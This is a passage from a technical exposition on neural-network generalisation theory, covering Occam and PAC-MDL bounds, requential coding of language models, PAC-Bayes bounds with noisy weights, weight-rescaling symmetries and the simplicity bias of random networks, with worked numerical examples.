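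The prior also depends on the training images. If the images fully determined their labels and training used a fixed seed, redrawing the labels would always produce the same network, which would take zero bits to describe given the images. All the information would lie in which images were in the training set, and a generalisation bound must include that information too.

### A test of the regret bounds

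To obtain a guarantee, Yang and colleagues use a theorem from *PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003) that is based on a communication game. In the game, m + n labelled examples are split at random into m training and n test examples. The receiver has all the images but does not know the split. A description with prior probability P must determine a predicted label for every image.

The receiver must not know the split because that knowledge can give bad models short descriptions. Suppose a short rule labels every image correctly. If the receiver already had the list of training images, a few extra bits would be enough to describe a model that uses this rule on the training images and gives a wrong label to all others. That model would have a short description, no training errors and a test error of 100%.

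Suppose the description leads to *a* training errors and *b* test errors. If the *a* + *b* errors are fixed before the data is split at random, the tail probability is the chance that at least *b* of them land in the test set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual number of test errors is at most the largest *b* for which this tail probability is at least *P*δ. A shorter description has a larger *P*, which gives a tighter bound.

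Yang and colleagues' description first names the split and then the network. The number of possible splits is C(m + n, m), the number of ways to choose m examples from m + n, and a uniform code gives each of them the same probability. With R for the average regret in bits, the threshold for the tail probability becomes

(1 / C(m + n, m)) × (δ/2) × 2^(−2R/δ).

A short calculation shows that this threshold is always too low to rule anything out. Take the worst case, in which the network gets all n test examples wrong. The tail probability is then the probability that a random split puts n of the n + a errors in the test set:

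C(m, a) / C(m + n, n + a) = C(n + a, n) / C(m + n, m).

At a test error of 100%, the tail probability is at least 1/C(m + n, m), with equality when there are no training errors. The threshold is 1/C(m + n, m) multiplied by δ/2, which is below one half, and by a power of 2 that is at most 1. The tail probability therefore exceeds the threshold, so the bound permits a test error of 100%. This holds for any training set, any test set and any regret, including zero.

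With three training examples and two test examples, for instance, there are ten possible splits. A network with no training errors that gets both test examples wrong has a tail probability of 1/10, the smallest that a random split can give. Specifying the split also multiplies the threshold by 1/10. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is therefore at most 1/10 × 0.025 = 0.0025, so the bound does not exclude this network.

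Their second theorem, which covers training with random choices, has the same problem. It bounds the KL divergence between the training error and the error on all m training and n test examples together. If the model gets every test example wrong, that divergence is at most log((m + n)/m). The bound is at least (1/m) log C(m + n, m), which is never smaller, because C(m + n, m) is the product of (n + i)/i for i from 1 to m, and each factor is at least (n + m)/m. The theorem therefore can't rule out a model that gets every test example wrong. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, as on CIFAR-100, the divergence for such a model is at most 0.26 bits, while the bound is at least 0.78 bits.

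The correlation is therefore the evidence that regret is related to generalisation, but part of that correlation follows from the definitions. By the identity above, the gap in log loss is one of the two terms in the regret per example. In these experiments, the last block holds about an eighth of the training images, and the network that codes it has trained only on the rest, so its loss on that block is close to an ordinary validation loss. Regret can be computed without a separate test set, but much of its predictive power comes from testing the network on training images before it learns from them.

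The identity also gives a simple limit that doesn't require describing the split. If the final network is on average no worse on new data than the earlier networks, the average gap in log loss is at most the average regret per example. For Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 network, the regret is at most 45,300/50,000, or 0.91 bits per label, while uniform guessing has a loss of 3.32 bits per label. This limit holds only on average over training sets, and its assumption rules out the kind of overfitting that an Occam bound has to allow for.

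### Requential coding

A prequential code for a language model transmits the exact training text. Most of its bits encode details that no model could have predicted, and these bits keep accumulating after the model has stopped improving. When Qiu and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, the prequential codes were longer than the models' raw 32-bit weights.

The receiver does not need that exact text, because other text from the same distribution would train an equally good model. Requential coding uses this freedom. It involves two language models: a teacher, which trains on real text and which only the sender has, and a student, which the sender and receiver both have. Each step works as follows:

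1. Both parties use the student and a shared random seed to generate the same numbered list of candidate batches of text.
2. The sender chooses a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the candidate's number, and the receiver regenerates the batch.
4. Both parties train their copies of the student on the batch.

Suppose the student gives the tokens A and B a probability of 1/2 each, while the teacher gives them 3/4 and 1/4. The sender can go through the candidates in order, accepting every A and each B with probability 1/3. The accepted token is then A with probability 3/4, matching the teacher. Coding a particular token with the student's probabilities would take 1 bit, but the KL divergence between teacher and student is 0.19 bits. If the two models gave the same probabilities, the sender could always accept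 the first candidate.

With a better acceptance rule, the average message takes at most

KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits,

where KL is the divergence of the teacher from the student for the whole batch. The extra terms would swamp the saving on a single token, but they are negligible for batches of over 100,000 tokens. The description length of the final student is then roughly the sum of these divergences over training. It depends on how much the teacher had to correct the student, and it does not directly depend on the number of weights or the randomness of the text.

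This is a valid code, because the receiver can rebuild the student from the messages, the seed, the starting weights and the training procedure. The teacher can depend on the real data in any way, since it affects the student only through the messages.

On web text and on images coded as sequences of pixels, the code was 10 to 100 times shorter per token than with prequential coding, and well below the estimate obtained by subtraction. Qiu and colleagues shortened the code further by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps. They also periodically reset the teacher to a copy of the student and retrained it on real data until its loss fell back to its previous level. This brings the teacher closer to the student without making the teacher less accurate.

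*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had already used the accumulated divergence between a teacher and a student to measure how much structure a model with limited computing power can learn from data. Using the requential code, Qiu and colleagues found that models learned almost nothing from random strings or simple repeating ones, a substantial amount from images, and the most from text.

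### Larger models with shorter descriptions

When Qiu and colleagues compared models at the same loss, requential coding gave larger models shorter descriptions, unlike quantisation. They took the smallest model's final loss as the target and measured how many bits each larger model needed to reach it. The number of bits fell as the parameter count rose about a hundredfold, up to 1 billion on web text.

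The same happened with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. An ensemble of eight 77-million-parameter models needed fewer bits than one such model to reach that model's final loss.

Larger models reach a given loss after less training, so the sender has transmitted fewer messages by that point. Their descriptions are shorter because they learn more from each token. The receiver also has to do more computation per token to rebuild a larger model, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of the reduction in description length comes from this extra computation.

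They then put the code length into the formula from *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. For comparison, they calculated the same bound for ordinary models, assuming that 4-bit quantisation causes no loss of accuracy, although real quantisation would do worse.

The requential bound and the test loss both improved as the models grew, with the amount of data fixed at 2 billion tokens. The quantisation bound was competitive only for small models. On web text split into single characters, the requential bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Uniform guessing among the 96 possible characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats per character.

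With 20 training tokens per parameter, the requential bound was again better than the idealised quantisation bound, and it tightened as the models grew. For the 247-million-parameter character model, the limit on the gap was 0.26 nats. Bits per parameter fell as a power of model size across the five largest models. If that trend continues, the limit on the gap will approach zero, but this is an extrapolation from models of at most about a billion parameters. Like the formula they use, these bounds cover new tokens after the training contexts, not new documents.

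Earlier bounds on fixed data tended to get worse as networks grew. In these results the bound and the test loss improve together, which removes one of the main mismatches between bounds and practice.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model for multiple passes over the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but after about one pass the complexity term rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound got worse. They interpret this as a prediction that the model gradually overfits. However, a rising upper bound does not prove that the test loss rises. Some increase is inevitable because the code adds bits at each training step and never removes any, even if later training erases what the student learned earlier.

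### The student and the cost of encoding

The description and the bound apply to the student, which trained only on text selected by the teacher. The original model may have a slightly lower loss, but it has no requential code. The student is like the compressed copies in the image experiments in this way, although its loss stays close to the teacher's. Measuring its description length also requires a new training run, whereas quantisation works on finished weights.

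Nobody could transmit a large model this way in practice, because the sender would have to examine about 2^KL candidates at each step. At one bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, a batch of 524,288 tokens has an average divergence of about 26,000 bits, so the sender would need about 2^26,000 candidate batches. Sending smaller blocks reduces the search but adds overhead for each message.

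Measuring the length is much easier. Qiu and colleagues draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the same distribution of training runs, and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The actual message length varies randomly around its average, but for a 100-million-parameter model they estimate with 99% confidence that the deviation is below 1%. The bound requires only that a short code exists, so it holds even though finding the codeword is impractical.

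## Continuous weights and the cost of precision

An exact real-valued weight has an infinite description length under a continuous prior. To make it finite, the sender has to reduce precision by rounding the weights or adding noise to them. Adding noise leads to PAC-Bayes bounds without requiring a codebook, but the resulting description length depends on how the prior distributes probability over different sets of weights that compute the same function.

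### Rounding or noise

Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sender rounds the weight to the nearest multiple of t. If t is small, the rounded value w has a prior probability of about t × P(w), where P(w) is the height of the prior's density at w. The description length is then

log₂(1/t) + log₂(1/P(w)) bits.

For a weight of 0.5, this is 4.8 bits at t = 0.1 and 11.5 bits at t = 0.001. Each halving of t adds one bit.

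In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp start from this code. With a normal prior centred on zero, the second term is a constant plus a multiple of w². If every weight has the same t, minimising the description length amounts to ordinary weight decay. But they call a single precision for all weights "a terrible waste of bits", because some weights can change a lot with little effect on the predictions. Rounding also makes training harder, since the description length does not change smoothly with the weights.

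Their alternative is to give each weight a normal distribution Q, with its own mean and spread, and to send a random draw from it. Recording the draw w to within a tiny tolerance t takes log₂(1/(t × P(w))) bits. The receiver recovers log₂(1/(t × Q(w))) of them under the bits-back scheme. The net length is log₂(Q(w)/P(w)). Because t cancels out, the sender can record the draw as finely as necessary without increasing the net length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with introducing this kind of coding in 1990, three years before Hinton and van Camp applied it to neural networks.

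### The cost of a noisy weight

The average net length is the KL divergence from the prior P to the posterior Q. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the posterior have mean μ and standard deviation σ. From the formula for the normal density,

ln(Q(w)/P(w)) = ln(s/σ) + (w − m)²/(2s²) − (w − μ)²/(2σ²).

Averaging under Q turns (w − μ)² into σ², so the last term becomes −1/2. It turns (w − m)² into σ² + (μ − m)². The cost of the weight in nats is therefore

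KL = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − 1/2.

When the weights have independent noise, the description length of the whole network is the sum of the description lengths of its weights. For each weight, the first term accounts for precision and grows as the noise shrinks relative to the prior's width. The second term grows with the distance between the trained weight and the centre of the prior.

These are the costs of a weight with mean 0.5 under a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

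| Standard deviation of the noise | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.4 |
| 0.01 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 |

At low noise levels, a weight that can tolerate ten times as much noise takes about 3.3 fewer bits to encode. A weight that has no effect on the predictions can keep the prior as its posterior, which takes no bits, so a network can have millions of weights and still have a short total description length.

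Adding noise to a weight takes only slightly fewer bits than rounding it to the same accuracy. Rounding to intervals of about 0.35 gives errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and takes about 3.0 bits, compared with 2.8 for noise. The advantage of noise is that each weight can have its own noise level, which the sender does not have to transmit because the receiver works it out by repeating the training.

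More noise makes the predictions worse, so the best level is a compromise. Suppose noise with variance σ² adds Hσ²/2 nats to the length of the training labels, where H is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that weight. The sum of this and the KL cost is smallest when

σ² = 1/(H + 1/s²).

When the curvature H is much larger than 1/s², quadrupling it halves the best noise level and adds about one bit to the weight's description length.

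### Peptides and flat minima

Hinton and van Camp tested their method by predicting the effectiveness of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Each molecule had 128 measurements, and the network had 521 weights but only 105 training examples. They measured error relative to always guessing the average, which scores 1. Ordinary training scored 0.967 on the 420 test molecules. Of five runs with noisy weights, the one with the shortest total description length scored 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 of carefully tuned weight decay.

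Those runs did not find the shortest description. To stop the optimiser from settling on weights that carried almost no information, Hinton and van Camp started by counting only 5% of the weights' description length and gradually raised this share to 100%. Without this schedule, training led to a network that ignored its inputs and always predicted the average. This network had a shorter total description than any of the others. Hinton and van Camp call this "a serious embarrassment" either for MDL or for their way of describing the weights.

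The code is probably part of the problem, because it requires independent noise on every weight and so overstates the information in weights whose errors could cancel out. Blier and Ollivier later found that variational codes for image labels were long, which suggests the same weakness.

In the peptide experiment, Hinton and van Camp also fitted the prior to the trained weights. The prior was a mixture of five normal distributions with adjustable means, spreads and proportions, which gave it 14 free parameters. They left the bits needed to send these parameters out of the total description length. An Occam or PAC-Bayes bound would have to count those bits, and 14 parameters are a lot for only 105 examples.

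Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, applied the idea to regions of weight space instead of individual weights. They define a flat minimum as a large connected region in which the error stays roughly constant. At a sharp minimum, small changes to the weights raise the error sharply, so the weights need a precise description. Their algorithm searches for flat minima, and their argument does not assume normal distributions.

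Under a uniform prior, weights that can vary more without much effect on the error take fewer bits to describe. Suppose each of 1,000 weights lies between −1 and 1, and the error stays about the same when all of them vary by up to 0.1 from their trained values. The acceptable region covers a tenth of each weight's range, so identifying it takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per weight and about 3,300 bits in all. If the weights can vary by only 0.001, the region covers a thousandth of each range and identifying it takes about 10,000 bits.

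### From noise tolerance to a guarantee

A short description in this sense becomes a limit on test error through the PAC-Bayes bound, with KL divergence as the complexity term. Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, computed such bounds for small networks with two hidden units. Their method works on a network after training:

1. For each weight, find the amount of noise that lowers training accuracy by a fixed target, such as 1 percentage point, while the other weights stay fixed.
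2. Apply noise to all the weights at once. Because this usually does too much damage, shrink every noise level by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy matches the target.
3. Draw many networks from the resulting distribution, estimate their average training error, and put it into the PAC-Bayes bound.

One test used 100 artificial examples with 25 inputs, only one of which carried information about the label. The other used 200 examples from ADULT, a standard dataset of census records. The bounds were non-vacuous and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best earlier bounds for neural networks. On ADULT, noise that lowered training accuracy by 1 point raised the error on new data by only about half a point.

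The bound also roughly indicated when to stop training. It was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples in both tests, whereas the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the artificial data and 18,000 on ADULT.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that a single weight in a large network often has almost no effect on training error. Noise in a large group of weights can still matter, so testing weights one at a time does not show how to divide the noise among them.

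Dziugaite and Roy instead adjusted all the noise levels together by gradient descent on the bound itself. They used the 55,000 training images in their copy of MNIST and grouped the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. After ordinary training, they gave each weight a normal distribution centred on its trained value. They then took 200,000 further steps, changing the means and noise levels to lower the sum of the average training loss under the noise and the complexity term of the PAC-Bayes bound. They drew 150,000 networks from the resulting distribution to estimate its training error.

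The bounds hold with 96.5% probability:

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, ordinary network | Test error, noisy network | KL divergence in nats | Bound for noisy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
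| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. The best bound uses a description of 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, which is one bit for every 63 weights. The noisy network misclassifies 2.8% of its training images. Dziugaite and Roy used a version of the bound that is tighter at low training errors. The square-root version would have given an error bound of about 24%.

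The KL divergence grows much more slowly than the number of weights. The largest network has about five times as many weights as the first one in the table, but its KL divergence is only 66% higher. The bound still gets worse as the network grows, while the test error stays about the same. The later compression bounds for images show the same pattern.

With random labels, the KL divergence is about 290,000 bits, and the noisy network still gets 11% of the labels wrong. The bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels, but listing the labels would take only 55,000 bits, so this code is far from the shortest available. Dziugaite and Roy remark that the optimiser should ideally have stopped fitting the labels and brought the KL divergence close to zero.

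### The centre and width of the prior

The cost of a network depends heavily on the prior, even when the weights and their noise levels stay the same. Take the weight with mean 0.5 and noise of 0.1 again:

| Centre of the prior | Standard deviation of the prior | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 18.0 |
| 0 | 0.51 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

A narrow prior requires more bits to encode weights far from its centre, while a wide prior requires more bits for precision. For a million such weights, changing the prior's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.51 saves nearly 16 million bits. The zero in the last row cannot be achieved in practice, because a prior centred on the trained weights would depend on the training data.

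A union bound lets researchers choose the prior's width after training. Langford and Caruana fixed a list of possible widths in advance and gave each one a share of the permitted failure probability. In Dziugaite and Roy's list, each prior variance is about 1% smaller than the one before, starting from 0.1. The variance at position j gets a share of 6/(π²j²), and these shares add up to 1. Their search began at a variance of e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025, which is near position 370. Choosing that position adds about 12 nats to the complexity term, which is small compared with a KL divergence of 5,144.

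The centre has one value for every weight, so a list of possible centres would be far too long. Dziugaite and Roy used the random initial weights as the centre, which is valid because they do not depend on the training data. The description length then depends on how far each weight moved during training, instead of on its distance from zero.

Dziugaite and Roy report that centring the prior on the initial weights gave much better bounds than centring it on zero. They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.04, cut off at twice that value. If the prior for the 471,000-weight network were centred on zero with a variance of e⁻⁶, the distance between zero and the initial weights would, by a rough calculation, add almost 120,000 nats to the bound's complexity term before any training. A wider prior would reduce this amount but increase the number of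 nats needed to specify the weights precisely.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

A harder problem remains even when the width and centre are chosen well. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number therefore multiplies its output by the same number. If someone multiplies all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function. This rescaling can change the description length of the weights even though it leaves the test error the same.

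Consider a network with one hidden unit, one incoming weight and one outgoing weight. Both weights have a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both have a posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Rescaling the weights rescales their noise as well:

| | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posterior | mean 0.5, s.d. 0.1: 2.8 bits | mean 0.5, s.d. 0.1: 2.8 bits | 5.6 bits |
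| Rescaled posterior | mean 5, s.d. 1: 18.0 bits | mean 0.05, s.d. 0.01: 5.9 bits | 24.0 bits |

Both rows describe the same distribution over functions. Larger factors increase the description length without limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the KL divergence grows with the square of the factor.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used rescaling to argue against the claim that flat minima generalise better. Dividing a weight by 10 makes the loss a hundred times more curved in that direction. They proved that any minimum with some curvature in a ReLU network has an equivalent that is arbitrarily sharp by the usual curvature measures.

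All minima with non-zero weights in both layers are equally flat if flatness is measured by the volume of the surrounding region of nearly constant error. The scaling factor can grow without limit, so each of these regions has infinite volume. Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness cannot predict generalisation unless someone first specifies and justifies the parameters used to measure it.

They also show that a carefully chosen one-to-one change of parameters can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp. For instance, storing the cube root of each weight instead of the weight itself can change a minimum's sharpness without changing any prediction.

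Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that KL divergence does not have this defect. It stays the same when the prior and the posterior undergo the same change of parameters. In the example, rescaling the prior as well would give it a standard deviation of 10 for the incoming weight and 0.1 for the outgoing one, and each weight would again cost 2.8 bits. The cost rose to 24 bits because the rescaling applied only to the posterior.

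The fault therefore lies in the prior, which assigns very different probabilities to weights that compute the same function, though nothing about the task justifies the difference. Similarly, a normal prior over the weights differs from a normal prior over their cube roots, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Both 5.6 and 24 bits give valid bounds on the generalisation gap, but 5.6 bits gives the tighter one. Ranking networks by this number of bits is risky, because the ranking may partly reflect how each network happens to distribute its scale between layers.

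Rescaling also affects methods that fit the width of the prior to the training data. In *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, Pal and Rai (2026) study a common method that chooses the width under which the training data are most probable, using the curvature of the loss to estimate that probability. They derive a formula for a network with one hidden unit and two weights. When the sum of the squared inputs equals the noise variance, the method selects a prior standard deviation of about 1.6 if both weights are 1, but about 10 if the weights are 10 and 0.1, even though the network computes the same function.

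Their remedy is to convert the network to a standard form, with a fixed balance between the incoming and outgoing weights of each hidden unit, before fitting the prior. All rescaled versions of a network then get the same fitted prior, but a PAC-Bayes bound would still have to account for fitting it to the training data.

### Reordering hidden units

Reordering the hidden units of a layer also leaves the function unchanged, but the description length of a posterior centred on one set of trained weights includes bits that specify one ordering. A layer with h fully connected units has h! orderings (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to h).

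Dziugaite and Roy calculate the possible saving for a prior that treats all orderings alike. Let Q* be the posterior that first draws a network from Q and then shuffles its hidden units at random. It has the same average error as Q, and its cost is

KL(Q*‖P) = KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖Q*).

With two hidden units, Q* puts half its probability on each ordering. If the two halves do not overlap, the saving is one bit. With h hidden units, the saving is at most ln h! nats. For 600 units that is about 3,240 nats, which is large compared with the 5,144 nats of Dziugaite and Roy's best network. However, the saving cannot be subtracted from that figure, which is relative to a prior centred on one random initialisation and so already favours a particular ordering.

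A saving of this size would require averaging over an enormous number of orderings. Dziugaite and Roy found no practical way to compute that average, so they centred the prior on the initialisation instead. The hidden units start with different random weights, and if training does not make them swap roles, the trained network stays close to the ordering that the prior favours.

Small experiments suggest that the effect is real. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) compares ordinary normal posteriors with posteriors averaged over all reorderings, in networks with one hidden layer. The averaged posteriors did better, and their advantage grew with the number of hidden units.

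### Merging equivalent weights

A more general solution is to treat all equivalent weights as a single outcome whose probability is the sum of theirs. Merging them in both the prior and the posterior cannot increase the KL divergence.

*PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) derives the excess in this inequality exactly. It proves that the KL divergence between two distributions over weights is the information needed to select the network's behaviour plus the average information needed to select among weights that produce that behaviour. Only the first term is relevant to errors. In the rescaling example, selecting the behaviour takes at most 5.6 bits, so at least 18.4 of the 24 bits only specify which of the equivalent weights to use.

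Rouchouse and colleagues apply the idea to rescaling and prove that a PAC-Bayes bound remains valid after merging all rescaled versions of a network. But they cannot calculate the merged bound's complexity term for a realistic network, because merging requires working with the product of the weights along each path from input to output. These products are not normally distributed even when the weights are, and the products for paths that share a weight are not independent.

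They therefore look for the rescaling of the posterior with the lowest ordinary cost. The search requires no extra allowance in the bound, because the bound already holds for every posterior at once, and rescaling does not change the posterior's predictions. In the two-weight example, the search would turn the 24-bit version back into the 5.6-bit one. For a normal prior centred on zero, they prove that one set of rescaling factors is uniquely best and that adjusting one hidden unit at a time converges to it.

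They tested the method on fully connected networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, trained on MNIST, and on a convolutional network with about 5.2 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Rescaling typically cut the KL divergence to a quarter of its original value and halved the bound, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. These reductions are consistent because the complexity term grows with the square root of the KL divergence.

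An arbitrary choice of scale therefore adds substantially to the description length of ordinary trained networks, even when nobody has deliberately rescaled them. The convergence proof does not cover priors centred on a random initialisation, so it does not show how much rescaling would improve bounds like Dziugaite and Roy's.

*Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (Beck and Ochs, 2025) applies the same inequality to symmetries of the data, such as an object keeping its label when it moves across an image. Beck and Ochs average a model's predictions over these transformations, which merges many models into one and can lower the KL divergence. Their bounds cover translations and datasets in which some positions are more common than others. This helps explain why building a symmetry of the task into a network can improve generalisation, but it does not remove the extra KL divergence from rescaled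 or reordered weights.

Ideally, the bound would use the KL divergence between the distributions over functions that P and Q produce. Dziugaite and Roy note that this divergence is never larger than the one over weights, but that the space of functions is too complicated for them to compute it. Removing known symmetries one at a time only brings the computed divergence closer to that ideal, whereas a prior defined directly on functions has no equivalent weights to merge.

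## Priors over the functions a network computes

Any prior over a network's weights also defines a prior over the functions it computes. A function's prior probability P is the probability that weights drawn at random from the prior over weights produce that function, and its description length is log₂(1/P) bits. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map.

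### From weights to functions

Consider a network with one unit and one input x, which is either 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If w and b are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the four possible functions have these probabilities:

| Function | Output for x = 0 | Output for x = 1 | Prior probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
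| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 | 1.4 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 1.4 |
| Copy the input | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Reverse the input | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 3 |

The constant functions are more probable because b contributes to both outputs, so the outputs tend to agree.

As Honavar and colleagues showed, part of the KL divergence over weights only selects among weights that compute the same function. To separate that part, let P(f) be the total prior probability of all the weights that compute f, and P(w|f) the share of it that belongs to particular weights w. Define Q(f) and Q(w|f) in the same way for the posterior. Then

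Q(w)/P(w) = Q(f)/P(f) × Q(w|f)/P(w|f).

Taking logarithms and averaging under Q gives

KL over weights = KL over functions + average KL within each function.

The last term is an average of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative. In the one-unit example, suppose the posterior is the prior restricted to positive values of w and b. These values hold a quarter of the prior probability, so the KL divergence over weights is 2 bits. They all compute "always 1", so the KL divergence over functions is only 1.4 bits. The other 0.6 bits come from restricting the weights to part of the region that computes this function. Rescaling or reordering hidden units also changes the weights without changing the function, so a prior over functions adds no bits for it.

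For an image classifier, a function in this sense is a list of labels for a finite set of images, usually the training and test images together. With two classes and 60,000 images, there are 2^60,000 such lists, too many to estimate their probabilities by counting how often each appears in random draws. The first experiments therefore used a much smaller problem.

### Random networks favour simple functions

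A Boolean function takes inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. With seven inputs there are 128 input combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each, which can express almost all of these functions. They drew its weights at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

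Some functions appeared many times in the 10 billion draws, whereas a uniform prior would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the thousandth most common function takes about 16 bits to encode, rather than the 128 bits it would take under a uniform prior. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect.

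Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the complexity of functions with a Lempel-Ziv compression method, which gives a low value to strings that repeat earlier patterns. Every function with a high probability had low complexity. A function's probability was also related to the size of its smallest Boolean expression.

A general argument explains why a common function has to be simple. Suppose it takes c bits to describe the architecture and the distribution of the weights. From that description, a program can calculate the probability of every function and construct the matching prefix code. A function with probability P then has a codeword of about log₂(1/P) bits, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about log₂(1/P) + c. If c is small, a function with a high probability cannot be complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a practical version of this limit,

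P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

where K is a computable estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on the function.

The inequality allows a simple function to have a low probability. It also does not prove that networks are biased, because an architecture that gave all 2^128 functions the same probability would satisfy it. The evidence for the bias comes from the experiments. In a larger test, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labellings again tended to be simpler, this time measured by how densely class boundaries lie around the images.

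### Weakening the bias

These experiments left open whether the bias causes networks to generalise, because some other property might be responsible. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the bias. They used networks with ten layers of 40 units and the tanh activation function, a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1. When the random weights of such a network are large, a small change in the input can change the output unpredictably, and the preference for simple functions weakens. They compared standard deviation settings of 1 and 8 for the weights. The method does not work with ReLU networks, whose bias barely depends on this setting.

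They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no training errors, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. When the target was simple, the networks with large initial weights made many more test errors than the others. When it was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. A learner that picked at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

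The networks with large weights were still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, which grows roughly as 2^K for complexity K. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this at a setting of 1. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.2K). Functions of complexity 100 are then about 65,000 times as probable in total as those of complexity 20, and a network that fits the training data will probably compute a complex function.

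Another experiment discarded every learned function with complexity above a fixed cap. The error of the learner that picked at random rose in proportion to the cap. The zero-error Occam bound has the same form, because about 2^K functions lie below a cap of K and a uniform code gives each of them K bits. For the networks with a setting of 1, raising the cap above the target's complexity made little difference. Their prior kept the error low without ruling out complex functions.

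Larger initial weights also change where training starts, so the optimiser might have caused the difference. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results without training. A function with an error rate of ε fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. They averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at each complexity level and multiplied the average by that level's prior probability. The resulting distributions closely resembled those of the trained networks for both settings and all three targets tested. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the prior.

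The evidence from images is less direct, because the problems were too large for Mingard and colleagues to repeat the prediction. In fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, larger initial weights increased the test error and, on MNIST, also made complex functions more probable in the prior. Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger than normal, so they observed only the effects of weakening it. They present their result as an explanation of why large networks generalise at all, and leave open why some networks generalise better than others.

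### The marginal-likelihood bound

A prior over functions leads to a PAC-Bayes bound with a simple complexity term. The posterior is the prior restricted to functions that make no training errors, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If these functions have total prior probability P(S), rescaling multiplies each one's probability by 1/P(S), so the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior is ln(1/P(S)).

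P(S), which statisticians call the marginal likelihood, is the probability that a network with random weights classifies every training example correctly. In the one-unit example, suppose the only training example has input 0 and label 1. The functions "always 1" and "reverse the input" fit it, so P(S) is 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 and the KL divergence is one bit.

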